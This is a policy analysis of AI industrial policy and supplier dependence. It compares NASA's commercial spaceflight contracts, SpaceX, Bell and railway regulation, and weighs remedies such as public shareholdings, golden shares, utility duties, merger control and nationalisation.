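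Fixed prices protected taxpayers from much of the extra cost of Boeing's Starliner capsule. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the extra costs passed $2 billion and that Boeing absorbed most of them. But NASA's safety panel concluded that adopting fixed prices while the vehicles were still in development had weakened the agency's technical oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. In 2026, NASA's auditors recommended that it withhold payments to Boeing until the agency certifies the capsule, and that it get access to companies' simulator tests, as Howell (2026) reports in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*.

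The competition did not last. NASA bought extra crew missions from SpaceX in 2022 without inviting other bids, and later cut Boeing's firm order from six missions to four. Cargo is less competitive than it looks. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA's Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation* points out that both cargo craft now in service, SpaceX's Dragon and Northrop Grumman's Cygnus, launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9. A problem with that rocket could stop both, just as a cloud outage could stop two AI services that run on the same cloud.

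NASA's record supports paying for a second supplier while the choice is still open. In 2019 a seat with Boeing cost about $35 million more than one with SpaceX, or $840 million more for the 24 seats on order. That is a high price, but without the competition NASA might have chosen only Boeing, the more experienced company, and would then have had no American spacecraft to carry its crews.

### What carries over to industrial AI

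Buyers of industrial AI start from a better position than NASA did. Several developers already sell capable general models, so a power company or a defence ministry can divide its work between them without paying anyone to invent a product. The buyer would still have to check that the developers use separate clouds, and give each developer enough real work to keep its staff and software ready. For specialised tasks, such as certifying turbine blades, there may be only one good product, and a buyer might have to fund a second, as NASA did.

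Fixed prices suit AI less well because costs fall quickly. Suppose a service costs its supplier $100,000 in the first year, and the cost halves each year after that. A buyer that agreed to pay $100,000 a year for five years would spend $500,000 on a service that cost the supplier about $194,000. Shorter contracts, or prices that follow the market, would avoid this. Payment for completed steps suits AI better, because a factory can withhold money until the software passes a test on the factory's machines.

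AI's rapid progress also makes slow remedies less effective. The Bell case took seven years from lawsuit to decree, and effective railway regulation took nearly two decades. If a court took that long to open up access to an AI model, few people would still want to use it. But the older remedies could work for assets that change slowly, such as factories, grid connections and approved production processes, and control of these assets may be how a brief lead in AI turns into lasting power.

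Railway law's duty to serve all customers on equal terms is a useful principle for AI. Enforcing it was hard even when the regulator only had to compare the price of moving a ton of coal. An AI supplier can favour its own factory without changing its prices, so a regulator would need to continuously measure the service each customer received.

The largest difference is that the supplier of a hosted AI model keeps control of it remotely. A company that used a Bell patent kept what it had learned, and a designer could not ground an aircraft already built under the 1917 patent pool. A hosted model is more like NASA's crew flights, where the supplier keeps the vehicle and sells rides. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would decommission the Dragon capsule, then the only American craft certified to carry astronauts to the International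 Space Station. He retracted the threat within hours. NASA's fixed prices did not protect it from such a threat, and its second supplier wasn't ready.

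## Whether to treat AI firms as makers of industrial policy

NASA decided that the United States needed private cargo spacecraft and then paid companies to build them. With AI, companies often decide what to build and the government helps afterwards. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to spend $500 billion, none of it public money, on up to 20 US data centres.

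Plans of this size are the main reason for calling some firms quasi-industrial-policy actors. The claim is that these firms choose which industries a country builds, where it builds them and who can use the results, on a scale that rivals government programmes. A government that accepted this claim might plan with the firms as partners, or hold them to duties like those of a public body.

### How private plans compare with public programmes

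| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Five US technology companies, on AI and data centres | $342 billion | 2025 |
| Stargate | $500 billion | Planned |
| Bezos's reported fund for buying manufacturers | Up to $100 billion | Planned |
| US programme to extend broadband | $42 billion | Whole programme |
| US government deals for shares in companies | About $30 billion | January 2025 to October 2026 |
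| EU plan for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | Planned |

Chen puts the combined spending of the five companies (Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) at an average of $28.5 billion a month. The Trump administration took 21 months to commit about that much to its 43 deals for company shares, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The broadband figure comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, and the European one from the AI Now Institute.

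Private spending plans therefore rival individual public programmes in size, but not the whole US government, which spends about $7 trillion a year, some 20 times as much as the five companies combined. The five also compete with one another, so nobody directs their combined spending. But each company's spending averages $68 billion, which is more than the entire broadband programme.

Chen cites an estimate that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That exaggerates the companies' importance, because builders and lenders would have put some of the same resources to other uses. Still, spending on this scale affects the resources available to other industries. US data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, over 4 percent of the national total, and one projection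 puts their use at 426 terawatt-hours by 2030. New factories have to compete with them for grid connections.

### What the firms need from governments

AI companies cannot levy taxes or pass laws, and voters do not elect their directors, but they get some of the benefits of state power by asking the government for them. The Department of Energy has picked four federal sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A tariff exemption for computer equipment was worth about $19 billion in 2025, and OpenAI has asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres. The government and companies therefore often decide together where a data centre goes, even when private investors pay for it.

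Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI helps foreign governments build data centres and set up national funds for start-ups, which is close to what an industry ministry does. But it announced the programme's first project, in Abu Dhabi, less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates access to advanced chips.

The claim that AI firms make industrial policy holds better for particular decisions than for whole companies. OpenAI comes close to this when it helps decide which country gets a data centre, but selling the same model to every manufacturer isn't industrial policy. When SpaceX allots its rocket launches, it affects which satellite companies can exist. Bezos would do something similar if he bought controlling stakes in manufacturers and decided which plants got Prometheus's best tools.

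### The case for planning with them

Companies can commit money faster than governments can. Congress has to pass a budget and an agency has to judge applications, while a chief executive may need only the board's approval. Construction is slower, and about half of the data-centre projects that foreign investors had announced outside the United States and China since 2022 were still unfinished in late 2025. In the United States, Trump has ordered agencies to exempt more data-centre projects from environmental review, which speeds them up but gives nearby residents fewer chances to object.

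Private investors also lose their own money when a project fails. J.P. Morgan estimates that $5 trillion of AI infrastructure would have to earn $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10 percent return. Chen replies that public loans, tax breaks and purchase guarantees move part of the risk to taxpayers without giving them a share of the profit. This is a good objection to some deals, such as the Pentagon's promise to the mining company MP Materials to buy the output of its new magnet factory at double the market rate for ten years. It is weaker for most data centres because, as Chen acknowledges, public support is still small compared with private investment.

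National security is a common argument for supporting AI companies, since a country whose own companies fall behind may have to buy from a rival. The AI Now Institute counters that the industry has used the race with China to resist regulation, including a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Dr Terzi, a researcher at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, raises a similar concern about SpaceX (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). He argues that no administration has much incentive to curb the company, because doing so would slow the United States in its rivalry with China. Terzi compares SpaceX to the East India Company, the English trading company that came to rule much of India. Security is a good reason to want domestic suppliers, but it supports having several, because a government that can't risk offending its only supplier is not very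 secure.

Another argument is that the public should share in the profits, especially if AI shifts income from workers to owners. A tax on profits could achieve this without making the government a shareholder, and it would treat all companies alike. The advantage of shares over a profits tax is that a company can't avoid the government's claim by booking its profits abroad.

Public support also gives a government leverage. It could offer federal land only to companies that agree to supply competing manufacturers on equal terms. So far the Trump administration has asked for little. It took no seat on Intel's board, and Chen mentions only one limit on a company's conduct, a ban on share buybacks at MP Materials. Cash gives a government little leverage over companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Land, permits and grid connections give it more, because a company that wants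 to build in the United States can't get them without some government's approval.

### The case against

A government that makes industrial policy with a few companies may end up serving their interests. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right US think tank, warns that companies with officials on their boards could use them to get rules that keep newcomers out, or an advantage in winning public contracts. Responsible Statecraft's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* predicts the opposite for arms makers, arguing that a government that owns part of a company can tell it to spend less on lobbying. To do that, the government needs votes in the company and officials willing to use them. The administration's stake in Intel came without a board seat, so for now the American Action Forum's worry is better founded.

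Government ownership also gives regulators a reason to be lenient with a company. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the government should be a neutral referee. If a new export rule cut Intel's value by a tenth, the government's shares, worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026, would lose about $4 billion. If the government owned half of the AI industry, a stake that Senator Bernie Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion to the public, a safety rule with the same effect would cost it $700 billion.

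A government that owns shares in only one chipmaker gains or loses when a rule moves business between that company and a competitor. One reply is that taxes already give governments a stake in the profits of companies they regulate. But taxes apply to every company, so the treasury collects roughly the same amount whichever chipmaker gets the business.

Investment decisions can become political too. Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his past ties to China, and days later announced that the company had agreed to give the government a stake. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the White House allegedly lobbied hard for his return. The next day Trump said it was probably not too late for the government to own part of Nvidia.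 He personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

Politicians can also misuse grants, contracts and tariffs, so politics would still influence industry even if the government owned no shares. The usual safeguard is a law that sets out who decides and on what grounds. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues, CBS News notes, but DeHaven says the current administration has assembled its portfolio without congressional approval.

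The most serious objection is that partnership could combine private and public power, which now limit each other. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 partly because the government held none of its shares. If the government had held half of the votes, officials might have replaced the directors who refused. An independent body could hold the shares instead, but it would protect the company only if the president couldn't dismiss its members for disobedience.

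These objections are strongest against public ownership under the president's control. They apply much less to published duties that bind every large supplier equally, because such duties give officials fewer favours to grant.

### OpenAI's proposals and its critics

OpenAI made its own case for industrial policy in a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. On its web page for the paper, the company describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants for work that develops them. More than 400 people and organisations had responded by June.

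The proposals in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* include higher taxes on capital, faster expansion of the power grid with public and private money, audits of the most dangerous models, clear limits on how governments use AI, and a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share of AI's gains. The paper recognises that wealth and control could become concentrated, and its main answer is to give people everywhere access to AI that they can use to gain influence at work, in markets and in politics.

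Wider access would spread the benefits of AI, but it could make the dependence worse. If every small manufacturer had a right to a cheap service from the same few developers, those developers could interrupt production at more of them. None of the 20 ideas concerns antitrust law or the cost of changing supplier. OpenAI does suggest that developers adopt governance that makes them accountable to the public interest, but it wants to encourage this, not require it.

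Two articles on the website Tech Policy Press criticise OpenAI's paper as public relations. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that it appeared while the company faced growing competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, compares the proposals with OpenAI's lobbying in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*. The company calls for audits, but in 2024 it opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers to submit safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Nemitz also objects that the investment fund depends on companies agreeing to contribute.

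OpenAI's lobbying is good evidence that it might resist a binding version of its own ideas. The lobbying doesn't show that the ideas are bad, and a legislature could make the fund or the audits compulsory. Nemitz's point about antitrust is more damaging, because it concerns what the paper leaves out.

Chen and the AI Now Institute published their criticism before OpenAI's paper, and it concerns public support for the industry more broadly. Chen wants governments to keep the power they now use but redirect it, for example by taking board seats, requiring worker representation or running parts of the industry as public utilities. The AI Now Institute stresses how companies benefit when governments treat the companies' success as a national interest. *Fighting For Democracy Amid the AI Race* (2026) also warns in its abstract that industrial policy without democratic control of the economy may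 consolidate corporate power.

Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson. He agrees that subsidies and partnerships favour a handful of dominant companies, and concludes that the government should stop choosing winners, stop subsidising technologies and use less AI itself. He thinks competition, contracts and private insurance would handle most risks better. He argues that regulation made industries such as energy brittle, citing the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. That is a poor example, because US pipelines had only voluntary security guidelines at the time, and the government made some of them compulsory after the attack.

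Critics on the left and the right thus agree that close ties between government and AI companies tend to protect the companies that are already large. Crews's remedy would remove one source of those companies' strength, but it wouldn't give customers who depend on a single supplier another one to turn to. Chen's remedy would give officials power over such a supplier, and would need strong safeguards against officials misusing that power.

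### Public shareholdings, from 5 to 50 percent

The US government agreed in August 2025 to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from a 2022 law that Congress designed to help chipmakers with grants and loans. The stake's value later reached $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, which is still a large gain for taxpayers so far. But Intel was one of 43 deals, and the gain doesn't show that buying shares produced more chip factories than a grant would have. The stake also does little to limit how Intel treats its customers, although Chen notes that officials might influence the company by threatening to sell.

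*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to a public fund. White House officials had been discussing a donation of OpenAI shares with Altman for more than a year, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Trump spoke of an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies".

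Donald Trump told TIME magazine "I might" when asked whether he would have the US government take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the leading AI developers, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. His administration is divided. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said "I hope not" when an interviewer asked about public stakes, BOL News reports. Michael also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives, but he would rather enforce existing laws.

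A 5 percent stake would give people little money. In June 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Five percent of both companies would be worth about $88 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $13 a year. The stake also wouldn't be large enough to stop a developer from cutting off a customer. Giving it up would cost each developer little if its competitors did the same, and might win the developer goodwill from the government that regulates it.

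Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of inviting government involvement to escape legal claims, such as those over copyright. Palantir sells to governments and has its own interest in how they work with AI companies. The article also notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's chief executive has called for nationalisation.

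Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Each company would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the fund, so the fund would own half the company and an existing 10 percent stake would shrink to 5 percent.

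The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual payment would give each American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block company decisions it considered harmful, and its representatives on company boards would have to promote its goals even at shareholders' expense.

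The tax would limit a founder's power because it applies to every class of share. If it covered a company in which one person held 82 percent of the votes, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, that person would keep 41 percent and the commission would have 50. But large companies would also have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and the public would get its stake in the AI part. If SpaceX had to do this, Musk could lose control of its data centres but keep the satellites and rockets, which give him most of his leverage over governments.

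Another problem is that a single owner with votes in competing companies can benefit from keeping prices high. Suppose one developer could cut its prices and gain $10 million in profit while its competitor lost $14 million. Shareholders with no stake in the competitor would want the price cut. A fund that owned half of each company would gain $5 million and lose $7 million, so it would do better if prices stayed high. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors and requires it to promote fair competition. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives have the same goals.

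Trump said in June that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. They differ greatly on control, since the White House was discussing an arrangement that relied on voluntary gifts of shares. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### Golden shares and duties to serve

A *golden share* gives a government a veto over certain company decisions without a large investment. The US government received one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In industrial AI, a golden share could let officials stop a supplier from moving a vital service abroad or selling it to a hostile owner. It would do little for a customer whose service quietly got worse, because there would be no formal decision to veto.

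The main danger of the veto is that officials could use it to bargain for other things. If a company needed approval to close a data centre, the president could ask for a favour in return. A short public list of the decisions the veto covers, with a right of appeal to a court, would reduce this danger.

*Public-utility duties* bind the supplier directly. A law could require any AI company on which critical infrastructure depends to serve all customers on equal terms, publish its prices and give long notice before withdrawing a model. Chen raises the possibility of running whole sectors this way, while Crews blames such regulation for making industries rigid. These duties target the last link in the chain by limiting the supplier's freedom to use its leverage. They could strengthen the first link, scarce capability, if only the largest developers could afford to comply, or if the regulator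 began protecting the companies it supervised, as happened with American railways and trucking.

The law could limit this cost by applying only to suppliers whose failure would halt essential services. To identify those suppliers, a regulator would need registers like the ones European banks keep. Suppliers may resist such disclosure. Nemitz reports that Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope secured a provision in EU law that keeps information on individual data centres' environmental performance confidential.

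### More suppliers and fewer mergers

Other policies try to prevent dependence instead of managing it. Gargiulo (2025) argues that the Pentagon and NASA can't rely on one contractor for critical operations, and points to the quarrel between Trump and Musk as a warning. Buying from several companies makes the government less dependent on the most capable one, which gives that company less leverage. Few people oppose this in principle, but the second supplier usually costs more and has to be truly independent of the first.

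Governments can also fund new suppliers. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recounts that United Launch Alliance dominated American launches in the mid-2000s and that SpaceX slowly displaced it. NASA funding helped SpaceX. Launch costs fell by almost 70 percent in some cases, according to AM 920 The Answer's *A Plan B for space?*, but the government came to depend on SpaceX. Public-private development can therefore replace one dominant company with another, unless the government keeps funding competitors after the first success.

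For industrial AI, a government could build shared test laboratories, pay for a second model where a task has only one good product, or fund open-weight models that factories can run themselves. OpenAI proposes a network of AI-equipped laboratories for science. Crews fears that federal money would give officials influence over such laboratories and leave it unclear who owns them. A programme that published its results and let any company use them would reduce these problems, though it might attract less private investment.

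Merger control acts earlier still, by stopping a company from acquiring scarce capability. A regulator could block an AI developer from buying one of the few foundries that cast turbine blades, or approve the purchase on condition that the foundry keeps serving other engine makers. Merger control can't prevent concentration that comes from a company making better products. Blocking a merger can also do harm, because combining an AI supplier with a manufacturer may lower prices. Merger control requires less new power than the other instruments, since the agencies and most of the laws already exist. Its main weakness is that authorities usually judge one purchase at a time.

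### Nationalising SpaceX or Starlink

Calls to nationalise SpaceX predate the speed limits on Ukraine's drones. In June 2025, during Musk's quarrel with Trump, Jacobin's *We Should Immediately Nationalize SpaceX and Starlink* (2025) objected to leaving so much of the space programme in one man's hands. In October 2026 Robert Reich, labour secretary under President Clinton, urged Democrats to prepare to turn SpaceX and Starlink into a public corporation. The Blaze's *'Defund Musk'* (2026) reports that Musk replied that "stealing companies is a serious crime".

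Jonathan Last, an editor at the conservative anti-Trump publication The Bulwark, argues that the risk would be unacceptable even if a wise and generous billionaire controlled SpaceX. He uses "nationalise" loosely, and thinks breaking up the company or regulating it aggressively might be enough. The columnist Don Surber objects that Last doesn't want to nationalise Lockheed Martin or Boeing, which Surber considers more important to defence. But the cases differ because an air force keeps the fighter jets it has bought, while SpaceX can change or withdraw a satellite service at any time.

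Cost is a bigger obstacle. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and Surber, in *The attack on SpaceX*, estimates this would cost about $2 trillion, more than a quarter of annual federal spending. Buying half of the shares on the market would be cheaper but wouldn't give the government control, because Musk's shares carry most of the votes. Surber adds that SpaceX owns the social network X, so taking it over would raise free speech questions. The government could avoid those questions by taking only Starlink, or only the part that serves the military.

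Public ownership would transfer Musk's leverage to the government and make elected officials answerable for the service. If the White House ordered the limits on Ukraine's drones, as some anonymous officials said, a president in charge of a state-owned network could have imposed them without Musk's cooperation. Allies who worry about American policy would have even more reason to build their own satellites. Nationalisation could also slow SpaceX down, and if its low costs depend on how it is run now, other buyers would pay more.

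Keith mentions tighter rules on service restrictions and stronger military contracts as milder alternatives to nationalising SpaceX. These would address the harm that has actually occurred, at a tiny fraction of the price. The case for nationalisation would be stronger if SpaceX refused such terms and no competitor could replace it.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Main supporters | Main opponents or obstacles | Link it would weaken | Link it might strengthen |
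|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 5 to 10 percent without board seats | Altman, Trump | Michael, Cato Institute | None directly | Weak checks, because the government profits from the company |
| Half of the shares, with votes | Sanders | American Action Forum | Owners' free use of leverage | Scarce capability, if the fund discourages competition |
| Golden share | Trump administration, for US Steel | Cato Institute objects to government stakes in general | Owners' free use of leverage | Weak checks on the president |
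| Public-utility duties | Chen, as an option | Competitive Enterprise Institute | Owners' free use of leverage | Scarce capability, if compliance is expensive |
| Several suppliers | Gargiulo | Higher cost | Dependence | Little, if the suppliers are independent |
| Merger control | Nemitz wants antitrust enforcement | Slow, case-by-case review | Scarce capability | Dependence, if it blocks a merger that would have created a stronger second supplier |
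| Public-private development | OpenAI, for laboratories and the grid | Competitive Enterprise Institute | Scarce capability | Dependence on whoever wins |
| Nationalising SpaceX | Reich, Jacobin | Musk, Surber | Private leverage | Weak checks on the president |

Buying from several suppliers and controlling mergers look like the safest first steps, because they work before any company has leverage and mistakes are fairly easy to reverse. Utility duties are the better choice where a second supplier is impractical, as with a satellite network that no competitor will match for years. Public shareholdings mainly share a company's financial gains with the public. They limit the company's power only if they carry voting rights, in which case the public also needs safeguards against misuse by whoever casts the votes.

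### What the bills in Congress cover

The main US bills on frontier AI deal with dangerous models and contain little about who owns them. The news site Transformer described three in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. These measures could keep a developer from releasing an unsafe model, but they don't address a customer's cost of switching developers or a developer's purchase of factories.

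Government reviews could affect concentration indirectly by taking a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. A $50 million review would cost about 0.1 percent of the annual revenue Anthropic was on course to earn as of May 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a company that earned $200 million. Congress could prevent this by exempting smaller developers or paying for the reviews itself. If the law required it, a regulator with access to developers could also collect the missing information about which utilities and factories depend on them.

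Sanders's bill is the clear exception because it deals entirely with ownership. Democrats also plan to examine the government's existing shareholdings, and some have already asked for documents about MP Materials and two other mining companies. They want to know whether owning shares influences permits and other official decisions, and what happens to taxpayers' money if the investments fail.
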